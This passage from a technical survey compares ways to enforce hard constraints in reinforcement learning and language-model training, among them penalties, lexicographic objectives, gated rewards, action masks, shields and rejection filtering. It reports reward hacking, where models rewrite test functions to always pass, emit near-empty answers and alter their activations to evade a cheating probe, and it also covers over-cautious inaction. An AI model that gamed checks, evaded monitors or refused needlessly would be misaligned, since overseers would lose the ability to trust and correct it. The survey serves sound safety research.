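A penalty discourages violations, but a model can also avoid them by doing nothing. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems using only a penalty for each proof step that caused an error, with no reward for a finished proof. Its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs. Adding a credit for valid steps rescued only one run of three.

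Keeping the task reward doesn't always prevent the problem. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point for success and loses M points for deleting protected files. If it succeeds in 12% of attempts and deletes protected files in 37.5%, its average score is 0.12 − 0.375M, so doing nothing scores higher whenever M is above 0.32. But M must exceed 1 for a failed attempt that follows the rule to score higher than a successful one that breaks it. Until the agent learns to work without deleting protected files, no value of M can both make attempting the task worthwhile and make following the rule matter more than success.

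Li and Shi therefore combine the penalty with a credit for the compliant action and a few demonstrations of it, and reduce these signals once the agent complies reliably. They also advise penalising specific bad actions but never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps. When a rule is a hard constraint, an inactive agent is still better than one that deletes files.

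Several small penalties can have the same effect as one large one. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to write social media posts. Good posts typically earned 0.1 to 0.8 points. Separate penalties of 0.1 to 0.3 points applied to copying the prompt, repetition, lack of variety, suspicious patterns and empty responses. One post could incur several penalties and lose more than it could earn. The model began to repeat the prompt, and later its own system instructions.

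Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60% to 75% and recommend keeping their maximum total below half of a typical positive reward. This advice conflicts with the requirement that M exceed the range of r. It makes sense for faults of style, where a very good post can make up for some repetition. With a hard constraint, though, a violating output with a high enough r would score higher than a compliant one. The evidence for the advice is weak, because the paper reports no controlled comparison and gives the original maximum penalty as 0.85 points in one place and 2.8 in another.

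## Putting the constraint first in a fixed order

A lexicographic rule ranks by the check c first and uses the learned reward r only to break ties, so the landlord letters rank A, C, B, D. The compliant letters, A and C, come before B and D, which disclose the address, and r determines the order within each pair.

Adding a constant to r or multiplying it by a positive number can't change this order, because the rule never trades r off against c. A violation therefore counts just as much whether r is positive, zero or negative. A large additive penalty gives the same order, but only while r stays within the range the designers allowed for.

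The order has to be turned into numbers for training, and one simple option is to score the letters by rank, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. GRPO then gives A an advantage of 1.34, C 0.45, B −0.45 and D −1.34. This scoring discourages every violation as long as at least half the group complies. If only one letter in a group of eight complied, the best violation would rank second and get an advantage of 1.09, so training would make it more likely.

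### Ranking policies instead of responses

The rule becomes much stricter when it ranks whole policies by their expected violations, because no gain in reward can then make up for any increase in the probability of a violation. For example, a policy that discloses an address in 0.99% of its letters and averages r = −1 ranks above one that does so in 1.00% and averages r = 2.

Individual letters often tie on c, because each one either contains the address or doesn't. Policies rarely tie on c unless they never violate the rule, so r may have almost no influence on which policy ranks first.

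If designers instead limit the average cost to 1%, both policies are acceptable and the one that writes better letters is selected. But designers have to know what limit is achievable. If even the most compliant policy violates the rule 2% of the time, no policy meets the limit, whereas a lexicographic ordering still selects that policy.

### The axioms behind the order

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out which preferences lead to such an order. They start from the four axioms of expected utility theory, which concern preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes:

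- Completeness: any two lotteries can be compared.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as s, then p is at least as good as s.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if q ranks between p and s, some mixture of p and s is exactly as good as q.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if maximising the average of a single number. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that, without Continuity, the other three axioms still lead to maximising an average, but of a list of numbers compared lexicographically.

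Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom called Safety First, which breaks Continuity. It assumes an unsafe outcome o† so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. For all safe lotteries p and q and every ε > 0,

ε × o† + (1 − ε) × p is worse than q

Suppose o† is disclosing the address. C ranks between A and disclosure, so Continuity requires some mixture of A and disclosure to be as good as C. No mixture is, because with no chance of disclosure the mixture is just A, which is better than C, and with any chance of disclosure it is worse than C.

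A single finite reward can't represent this preference, because a small enough risk is acceptable under any finite penalty, as in Besanson's example of the risky action. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

Their theorem for one unsafe outcome gives each safe outcome the pair (0, utility) and the unsafe outcome the pair (−1, 0). With r as the utility and a check that gives only 0 or 1, this is

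(c − 1, r × c)

The product rule therefore uses the second entry of a lexicographic objective without the first, the average c. When both entries are used, the product does no harm. Adding k to every r adds k times the average c to the second entry, but that entry is used only to compare policies with the same average c, so the addition is the same for each and their ranking doesn't change.

The result extends to sequences of events with one more axiom, that past events don't affect preferences about the future. An unsafe event then ends the sequence with a value of (−1, 0), which also cancels any reward earned earlier. Constraints as Terminations, by contrast, reduces only the current and later rewards.

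If every part of the reward is discounted, the lexicographic objective also has one deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. With a limit on average cost instead, the best policy may have to act at random, for instance by taking a risky shortcut just often enough to use up its 1% allowance.

### How agents learn a fixed order

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed two families of algorithms for learning such policies.

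The value-based algorithms estimate each action's total future reward on each signal. The agent keeps the actions whose estimated safety is within a tolerance τ of the best, then picks one of these whose estimated task reward is within τ of the highest. Suppose three actions have expected costs of 0.010, 0.012 and 0.200. With τ = 0.005, the agent keeps the first two and chooses between them by task reward. With no tolerance, it would always choose the first, even if the difference of 0.002 were only an estimation error.

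The team proves that these algorithms converge to a lexicographically optimal policy if, among other conditions, τ is smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of any two actions. They call this condition quite strong because designers can't normally know that difference beforehand. Taken literally, the condition also rules out exact ties, which are when the second priority should be used to choose between actions. Presumably it refers to the smallest nonzero difference.

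For any other τ, a weaker guarantee applies to the first two priorities. The policy's eventual loss on each is at most τ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the expected discounted cost can be up to 0.1 above the minimum, because a small tolerance at each step adds up over an episode.

The policy-based algorithms use Lagrange multipliers. They give priority to improving safety, record the level reached, and improve the task reward on the condition that safety stays within τ of that level. Both steps run at the same time, with faster updates for safety. In effect, the agent is trained on a weighted sum with changing weights, much as in the constrained methods, but the safety limit comes from training instead of from the designers.

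Skalse and colleagues compared one value-based and two policy-based algorithms with three constrained methods: RCPO, which limits the average cost; AproPO, which sets bounds on both reward and cost; and VaR_AC, which limits the probability of a high cost. They ran each algorithm ten times in three simulated environments.

| Task | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart without leaving a safe zone | Good for all except VaR_AC | Highest for the value-based algorithm, lowest among the safer methods for the two policy-based ones |
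| Cross a grid while avoiding unsafe squares | Best for the value-based algorithm, worst for AproPO | None for the value-based algorithm, highest for the policy-based ones |
| Drive through a busy intersection | About as many collisions as a random driver, for every method | Highest for one policy-based algorithm and RCPO |

These results are encouraging but hard to compare directly, because the constrained methods only had to keep cost within a limit while the lexicographic ones had to minimise it. The team says the agents at the intersection failed "gracefully" because they still learned to reach their destination. That description is generous if avoiding collisions is a hard constraint, since an agent that can't learn to avoid them arguably shouldn't be driving.

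### When the first priority never settles

The grid result illustrates the main objection to a strict order. At each step, the environment moves the agent in a random direction with probability 0.1, so walking near an unsafe square always carries some risk. The value-based algorithm was the safest but never earned any reward, probably because it kept avoiding small risks instead of heading for the goal.

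The same problem arises with language models. A model can nearly always make violations slightly rarer, for example by refusing more requests, and a strict order ranks even a slight reduction above any gain in the learned reward.

Sampling noise makes this worse. If two policies both break a rule 1% of the time and developers test each on 1,000 responses, the measured rates will typically differ by 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points. Under a strict order, that difference alone would determine which policy ranks higher, regardless of r.

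The usual reply is to treat small differences in c as ties, but some definitions of a tie make the comparisons circular. Suppose two values of c tie when they are within 0.05 of each other, and three responses have c = 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98 with r = 3, 2 and 1. The first beats the second on r, the second beats the third on r, and the third beats the first on c.

*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by comparing every option with the best one and keeping only those whose higher-priority value is within a slack ε of the maximum. In the example, this leaves the responses with c = 0.94 and c = 0.98, and the first is chosen because its r is higher. A fixed threshold also prevents circles because it treats everything above it as equally good.

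Either reply reintroduces some violations. If the best achievable violation rate is 2% and the slack is one percentage point, the policy's violation rate will rise to 3% whenever that increases reward.

Rietz and colleagues also show how to write the order as a single reward. Let c be 1 for actions within the slack and 0 for all others, and let Q be the estimated value of the lower-priority task. The combined value is ln c + Q, which is minus infinity for a forbidden action. In their type of reinforcement learning, an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value:

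probability ∝ c × exp(Q)

This product can't reverse sign, because exp(Q) is always positive. If the landlord letters were the only options and Q equaled r, A would have a probability of about 95%, C about 5%, and B and D exactly 0. The algorithm never has to train on an infinite reward, because it learns the lower-priority task only on permitted actions. But it depends on the estimates used to decide which actions are permitted.

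### Approximations for language models

Language-model developers have mostly used simpler formulas that give the constraint priority only in some cases. An early example is Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), which used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, each scoring responses between 0 and 1. Meta trained on the safety score if the prompt was likely to elicit unsafe content or if the safety score was below 0.15, and on the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's test set, 55% of unsafe responses scored below this threshold, and 89% of the responses below it were unsafe.

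Because the switch replaces the helpfulness score with the safety score, a flagged violation gets a low reward however helpful it is. But the two scores share one scale, so a safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets a lower reward than an unsafe one with a safety score of 0.10. The paper reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the switch.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, put the rewards in an order of priority. Their method, Gated Reward Accumulation, sets lower-priority rewards to 0 when a higher-priority reward falls below a threshold, and otherwise adds them all. Unlike Trust-Anchored Gating, it lets the high-priority signal keep a negative score of its own. If a violation scores −M and compliance scores 0, the total is

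r × c − M(1 − c)

This is the shifted product again, so it works only if M is large enough to cover the most negative r.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, train models to meet requirements that a program can verify, such as using a keyword three times. The program's score V keeps its own term, and a reward model's score S only adjusts it:

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above a threshold α
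- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is at or below α
- V if V is 0 or less

The table applies the three formulas to the landlord letters and to an even worse compliant letter with r = −4. It assumes M = 1, α = 0, and safety scores of 0.95 for compliant letters and 0.05 for violations.

| Formula | A | C | Compliant, r = −4 | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the safety score | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
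| Gated Reward Accumulation | 2 | −1 | −4 | −1 | −1 |
| Verifier with a quality threshold | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Only the verifier formula scores every compliant letter above both violating ones. It uses S only to check whether S exceeds α, so a violation still lowers the score by at least 0.5 points when S is negative or zero.

However, the formula doesn't rank policies in the same order. A policy that always complies but writes poorly averages 0.5. One that writes well and complies with probability p averages 2p, which is higher whenever p is above 25%.

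Prompts with several requirements cause another problem. If each of n requirements adds 1 to V, a good response that misses one scores n, while a poor response that meets them all scores n − 0.5. The response that misses a requirement scores higher because the quality bonus is available whenever V is above 0.

### Results on software and instruction following

Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs in at most 15 turns. The main reward was −2 for never submitting a solution, −1 for submitting no changes, 0 for changes that failed the tests and 10 for a working fix. Correctly formatted and executed tool calls earned up to 0.4 points per turn.

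If these rewards are added together, 15 turns of tool use without a submission can earn 6 − 2 = 4 points. A failed fix submitted after five turns earns at most 2. The gated version withheld the tool rewards if the model submitted nothing or made no changes. All the tool rewards were zero or positive, so withholding them could never raise a bad attempt's total reward. The results are for SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems.

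| Training | Submitted a solution | Changed the code | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Rewards added, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gated rewards, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gated rewards, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

When the team simply added the rewards together, the model learned to repeat search commands until it ran out of turns. The gate prevented this, but the model learned to submit solutions without getting better at fixing bugs. When the team set the gate's threshold so low that it never withheld the tool rewards, submissions fell to zero after 75 steps. The model improved more slowly when only a working fix unlocked the tool rewards than when any submission unlocked them.

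Pyatkin and colleagues compared the verifier's score alone with the threshold formula for instruction following. They set α to 7, roughly the reward model's average score. IFEval and IFBench measure compliance with verifiable requirements, and AlpacaEval 2 measures general response quality.

| Training of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
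| Verifier only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier with a quality threshold | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The threshold recovered most of the lost quality but kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The scores may partly explain this, because for one requirement, the gap between a good and a poor compliant response is 1.5 points, three times the gap between a poor compliant response and a violation. Shorter training may also explain some of the difference, since the threshold run stopped after 1,100 steps, while the team's runs typically took about 2,000.

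A fixed α also doesn't account for the fact that a reward model's typical scores can differ from prompt to prompt. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that serves over 200 applications at the company T-Tech. Its training used the same formula but set α separately for each prompt, to the average score of eight responses from a much larger model. When trained with the verifier alone, the model had learned to write almost empty answers. Asked for an answer whose lines began with the letters of "EXAMPLE", it wrote only the seven letters.

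In tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, this threshold worked better than ones based on reference answers or on the model's own earlier responses. At 32 billion parameters, training with the formula raised the score on a Russian version of IFEval from 0.787 to 0.827. One measure of general quality rose from 92.5 to 94.9, but another, based on the company's own requests, fell from 66.0 to 64.3. The team didn't report a verifier-only run at that size, so it's unclear how much the threshold contributed.

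The same team ran into sign reversal when it multiplied a learned reward by a length factor to train a separate chat model. It fixed this by making the factor depend on the sign of the reward, so a 50% penalty turns a reward of 2 into 1 and a reward of −2 into −3. The penalty still has no effect on a reward of exactly 0.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured the effect of training on the verifier alone across five model configurations. The share of IFBench prompts whose requirements the models met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but a judge model's average rating of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Their method, CALIF, adds a bonus of 0.1 if the response's probability, given the request without its requirements, is close to that of responses the model wrote before training. CALIF raised the share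 to 34.6%, with an average rating of 4.59.

In this method, the verifier's score is the share of requirements met. Each prompt has at most five requirements, so each is worth at least 0.2. The bonus is too small to make up for missing one, unlike the 1.5-point adjustment in the earlier formula. But CALIF also gives 0 to responses that are too probable, because repetitive text is highly predictable. A fully compliant response can therefore score the same as one that violates every requirement.

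A strict order would still rank the verifier-only models higher because they break fewer requirements, even though their answers are much worse. Few users would agree with that ranking when the requirements are about format.

Yoon and colleagues also tested a version of the threshold formula in which a judge model's rating decides whether a compliant response gets the 0.1 bonus. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, this version met the requirements less often than CALIF but got higher quality ratings. Tülu 3 8B met the requirements on 26.9% of prompts, compared with 29.8% under CALIF, and its answers were rated 5.43, compared with 5.23. Qwen3-4B met them on 41.0% of prompts, compared with 43.3%, and its answers were rated 5.32, compared with 4.95. The judge used the same instructions in training as in the evaluation, which probably favoured this version in the quality ratings.

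## Rejecting violating outputs

Rejection removes violations instead of giving them a score. The word covers three different practices, which act at different times and guarantee different things.

| Practice | What goes in | What comes out | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking actions in advance | the situation and the possible actions | the permitted actions, or a safe substitute | no violations while the block is active, if its model of the environment is right |
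| Filtering outputs in use | finished outputs | an output that passes the check, or nothing | users never receive an output that fails the check |
| Dropping samples from training | a batch of scored samples | the same batch without the violations | training never directly reinforces a violation that the check catches |

All three remove outputs based only on the check c. Letters A and C pass, while B and D fail because they disclose the address. Subtracting 3 from every reward made the product rule favour disclosure, but it doesn't change which letters a filter rejects. The learned reward r only helps to choose among the remaining outputs. With a graded check, designers also need a cut-off, such as rejecting everything with c below 1.

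### Blocking actions in advance

An action mask is the simplest kind of block. A policy network gives each possible action a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The mask replaces the score of every forbidden action with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000. If four actions have equal scores and one is forbidden, the other three rise from 25% to 33% each and the forbidden one drops to almost zero. In effect, the mask multiplies by c as the method of Rietz and colleagues does, so it cannot reverse sign. Training does not update the score of a masked action, so it neither encourages nor discourages that action in that situation.

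*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compared masks with penalties in a small strategy game where an agent commands workers to harvest resources. Most commands are invalid because they name a map square with no unit on it. Picking a square at random selects a valid unit 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.3% of the time on the largest. The table shows average rewards over four runs, including the best result among penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

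| Map | Mask | Best penalty | Trained with the mask, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map. On the 10 × 10 map with a penalty of 1, agents stopped choosing invalid units but harvested nothing, an example of the excessive caution that large penalties can cause.

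Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) give another reason why training without a mask can fail in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. Suppose an agent can descend only at a staircase, which it has not reached yet. Training makes "descend" less likely everywhere else, and because the network uses the same parameters in every situation, the action also becomes less likely at the staircase. They prove that this decline can be exponential. In Craftax, a game with 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from about 2% to below 0.01% within 50 million frames. A penalty for breaking a rule could presumably do the same to an action that is forbidden in most situations but necessary in a few.

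A mask needs a test that works before the action happens. This is easy in a game but harder in text, because whether a word discloses someone's address depends on the words around it. In a physical system, an action may also be harmless now but make a violation unavoidable later.

Shields are designed to prevent such delayed violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds a shield from a formal statement of the rule and a rough model of what the environment can do. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment is the agent's opponent. An algorithm finds every state from which the agent can always prevent a violation, whatever the environment does, and the shield blocks any action that might lead out of those states.

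One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore stops the agent from opening the valve once the tank holds more than 93 litres, whereas a check based only on the current level would come too late to prevent an overflow.

The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace an unsafe choice. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both versions prevent violations if the real environment never does anything the model rules out. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could make it lead to a violation. A rough model still causes false rejections, because the shield has to guard against events that may never happen.

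The team tested shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. In Seaquest the shield prevented violations without changing performance, and in the water tank the shielded agents found the best policy sooner. These are small problems with simple rules, and the reported times for computing a shield were about two seconds or less.

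In a random environment, a shield may be unable to rule out violations completely. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a toolkit that calculates the lowest achievable probability of a violation, such as slipping into lava, and tests shields with different thresholds.

Blocking leaves the task reward unchanged. *FAITH* (2026), a method for training complex systems behind a learned safety filter, adds no safety term to the reward, so the policy does not have to trade task reward against safety. Unlike early termination, a block does not cancel later rewards, so an agent that expects only negative rewards gains nothing by attempting a violation. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a filter can eventually perform as well as one whose training accounts for the constraints, but the proof does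 not cover how quickly the policy learns.

### Filtering and resampling in use

A system can have a language model write a complete response, check it, and try again if it fails. If a share p of the responses pass, this takes 1/p tries on average. The landlord letters would take 2 tries if half of them comply and 20 if only 5% do. At 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of the first 20 tries passes, so the system needs a fallback, such as a refusal. Alshiekh and colleagues use a similar procedure for actions. The agent submits a ranked list, and the shield carries out the first safe action on it. If none is safe, the shield picks a safe action that isn't on the list.

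Filtering guarantees only that the output passed the check. Suppose the check catches 95% of violations and wrongly rejects 5% of compliant responses:

| Model's own violation rate | Average tries | Violations among delivered responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 7.1 | 32% |

The same filter is therefore much less reliable on a model that usually breaks the rule. False rejections increase the number of tries, and if the check's errors follow a pattern, they also make some kinds of harmless response rarer.

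Using the learned reward to choose among the responses that pass the check can make violations more common in what the system delivers. Suppose a model writes letters A and B equally often, and the check misses 5% of the Bs but never rejects an A. If the system delivers the first letter that passes, about 5% of deliveries disclose the address. If it writes 16 letters and delivers the passing one with the highest learned reward, about 33% do, because B has the higher reward and is delivered whenever at least one copy passes. Shifting the reward's zero point would not change these rates, because the choice depends only on how the reward ranks the letters.

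### Dropping violations from training

The third practice changes the model's training data. If the developers remove B and D before GRPO calculates the group's mean, the mean of A and C is 0.5.

| Letter | r | c | Reward minus mean | After dividing by the standard deviation | With an additive penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | +1.5 | +1 | 1.36 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 | dropped | dropped | −0.05 |
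| C | −1 | 1 | −1.5 | −1 | 0.15 |
| D | −1 | 0 | dropped | dropped | −1.46 |

Adding a constant to every r leaves the advantages of A and C unchanged. But B and D get no update of their own, whereas the penalty gives both a negative update. C gets a large negative update for being poorly written, even though it follows the rule.

Dropping B and D only after calculating the advantages would be the same as multiplying the advantages by c.

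When the developers drop the violations before computing advantages, the remaining letters' advantages always add up to zero. In a simple model where each letter has its own adjustable score, an update raises A's score, lowers C's by the same amount and leaves B's and D's unchanged. If all four letters were equally likely at first, C is now less likely than D, the equally poor letter that includes the address. In a real network, B could even become more likely, because it resembles A in everything but the address. Once all the compliant letters in a group have the same reward, their advantages are zero and learning stops, even if the model still discloses the address in a third of its letters.

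If every response in a group breaks the rule, rejection leaves nothing to learn from. A group with only one compliant response also provides no signal, because that response's reward equals the mean and its advantage is zero. With groups of eight and a compliance rate of 20%, about half of all groups have fewer than two compliant responses. With an additive penalty, the check would provide no signal only in the 17% of groups where every response violates the rule.

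### Imitating only compliant samples

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also drops violations, but it trains the model to imitate what remains instead of comparing the remaining responses with one another. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe a version called RAFT, which repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A program keeps the responses with the highest reward, usually those that pass a correctness test.
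3. Training makes the kept responses more likely.

For a hard constraint, the second step would keep the compliant responses. If training imitated all of them perfectly, the new probability of a response y would be

old probability of y × c(y) / old share of compliant responses

If the four letters were equally likely, A and C would each rise to 50% and B and D would fall to zero. The violations get no negative update, but they lose probability because the probabilities must sum to 100%. To use r, developers can keep only the best compliant response, which is A. Xu and colleagues do this in one variant of Constrained Generative Policy Optimization, weighting the response by its calibrated reward, which is always positive. With a weight based on raw r, the reward's zero point would matter again, and a negative weight would train the model against a compliant response.

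Most evidence on this method comes from mathematics, where the check is whether the answer is correct. Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that initially averaged 23.6% on three benchmarks. RAFT raised this to 52.3%, and a version that limits the size of each update reached 56.1%, almost the same as GRPO's 56.3%. RAFT improved faster at first, but its responses soon became less varied and GRPO overtook it.

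The team also found that most of GRPO's advantage over a simpler algorithm came from dropping prompts for which every answer was wrong, which the simpler algorithm trains on. Dropping them may work well for mathematics, but for a hard constraint it would mean ignoring the prompts on which the model always breaks the rule.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a larger gap. He trained a 4-billion-parameter model on counting problems with GRPO and with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, using the same prompts and correctness test for both. GRPO scored 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points higher, even though he tuned the settings only for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Unlike in RAFT, he sampled all the responses from the untrained model at the start. Sampling new responses in each of three rounds closed only about 30% of the largest gap, so old samples explain only part of it.

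Rejection also changed the mix of examples in his data. The 34 hard prompts in a set of 100 supplied only 595 of the 7,961 responses that passed. Five prompts supplied none, despite 192 attempts each. With a hard constraint, the kept examples would likewise come mostly from prompts where compliance is easy. Limiting the number of examples per prompt can help. In *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models that judge code, keeping at most five correct responses per group raised the score from 51.2 to 67.2.

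### Penalising or screening out flagged samples

A 2025 benchmark compared penalties with screening, which means dropping flagged samples before the update. Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that ran the tests with one that always passed. A correct solution or a successful cheat earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned 0.5. Without intervention, the model found the loophole within about 100 steps in every run, and the trained models cheated in 79% of test responses.

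The penalty cancelled the 3 points whenever a monitor flagged a response as cheating. There were five monitors: a perfect one, two versions of it with random errors that cut accuracy to 90% and 70%, a probe of the model's internal activations, and another language model acting as judge. Each combination had three training runs.

With the perfect monitor, cheating fell to about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening. The models also programmed better than one trained without the loophole. But under screening, attempts to replace the tests continued to increase among responses that also solved the problem. The monitor did not flag these responses because their solutions were correct, and nothing else discouraged the attempts.

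With less accurate monitors, the penalty prevented cheating more reliably. Using the probe, the penalty prevented cheating in all three runs and screening in two of three. Using the judge, whose accuracy fell to about 50% during training, the model learned to cheat in two of the three screening runs. Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Screening hurt programming ability less than the penalty did, with scores 2.3 percentage points higher at the same monitor accuracy, probably because a false alarm only discards a good solution instead of training the model against it.

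The one penalty run that failed used the monitor with 90% accuracy. A cheating response earned 0.5 points when caught and 3.5 when missed, or 0.8 on average, while an honest failure earned at most 0.5. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average for cheating to −0.1.

Screening has no equivalent setting. Suppose 10 of 16 attempts cheat, the monitor catches nine of them, and the other six attempts are honest failures. With a penalty of 4, the advantages of the ten cheating attempts add up to about −2.3, so the net effect is to discourage cheating. Screening leaves only the six honest failures and the missed cheat, which gets an advantage of +2.4. Something similar happened in one failed run, where the monitor removed more than half the samples and the few cheats it missed dominated the updates.

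Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) returned to the same loophole in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, with ten runs per setting. This time the model learned to cheat in most runs despite a penalty from a probe or a judge. The new probe was trained on other kinds of data, not on this task, which may explain why it did worse than the earlier one. Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better, but they also increased the incentive for the model to change its internal activations so that the probe no longer detected cheating. Screening completely prevented that change, although some models still cheated in ways the probe had never been able to detect. With a language model as judge, screening had no advantage.

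Wong and colleagues therefore recommend screening outputs when the monitor is a probe. In a medical chat task, screening helped reduce the model's tendency to agree with patients' wrong diagnoses, but in a biography-writing task it made the probe slightly less effective. The choice between screening and a penalty seems to depend on the monitor. A penalty is better when the monitor's errors are random and the penalty is large enough to allow for them. Screening is safer when the model could learn to evade the monitor, or when false alarms are common and harmful.

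Developers can also drop violations before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the number puzzles with editable tests, removed all cheating examples from the data that the model first imitated. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Penalties during reinforcement learning also preserved honest performance, but they require a reliable check the whole time, while filtering requires one only once.

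### When the filter is removed

A policy trained behind a filter may never learn to follow the rule itself. If a shield replaces an unsafe action and the agent gets the reward for the safe substitute, the agent is not penalized for proposing the unsafe action. Alshiekh and colleagues note that such proposals can then be part of an optimal policy. Penalizing these proposals would teach the agent to avoid them but would not guarantee that it does, so the shield has to remain active after training in either case.

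In the strategy game, Huang and Ontañón's agents kept 84% of their reward on the smallest map when the mask was removed, but only 43% on the largest, where they chose a nonexistent unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. They still did better than most agents trained with penalties. The drop was larger in Craftax, where Zabounidis and colleagues' best masked agent scored 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it. A similar agent that had never used a mask scored 43.9.

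The mask always determined which actions were valid, so training didn't require the masked agent's network to learn this. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict the mask as well. This agent scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with its own predictions in place of the mask. The predictions were about 99% accurate, which is good enough for a game where an invalid action usually wastes a turn, but with a hard constraint the remaining errors could be violations.

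Another solution is to keep the filter and train the policy to work with it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, and its robots learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. This makes the filter less disruptive, but the robots still depend on it for safety.
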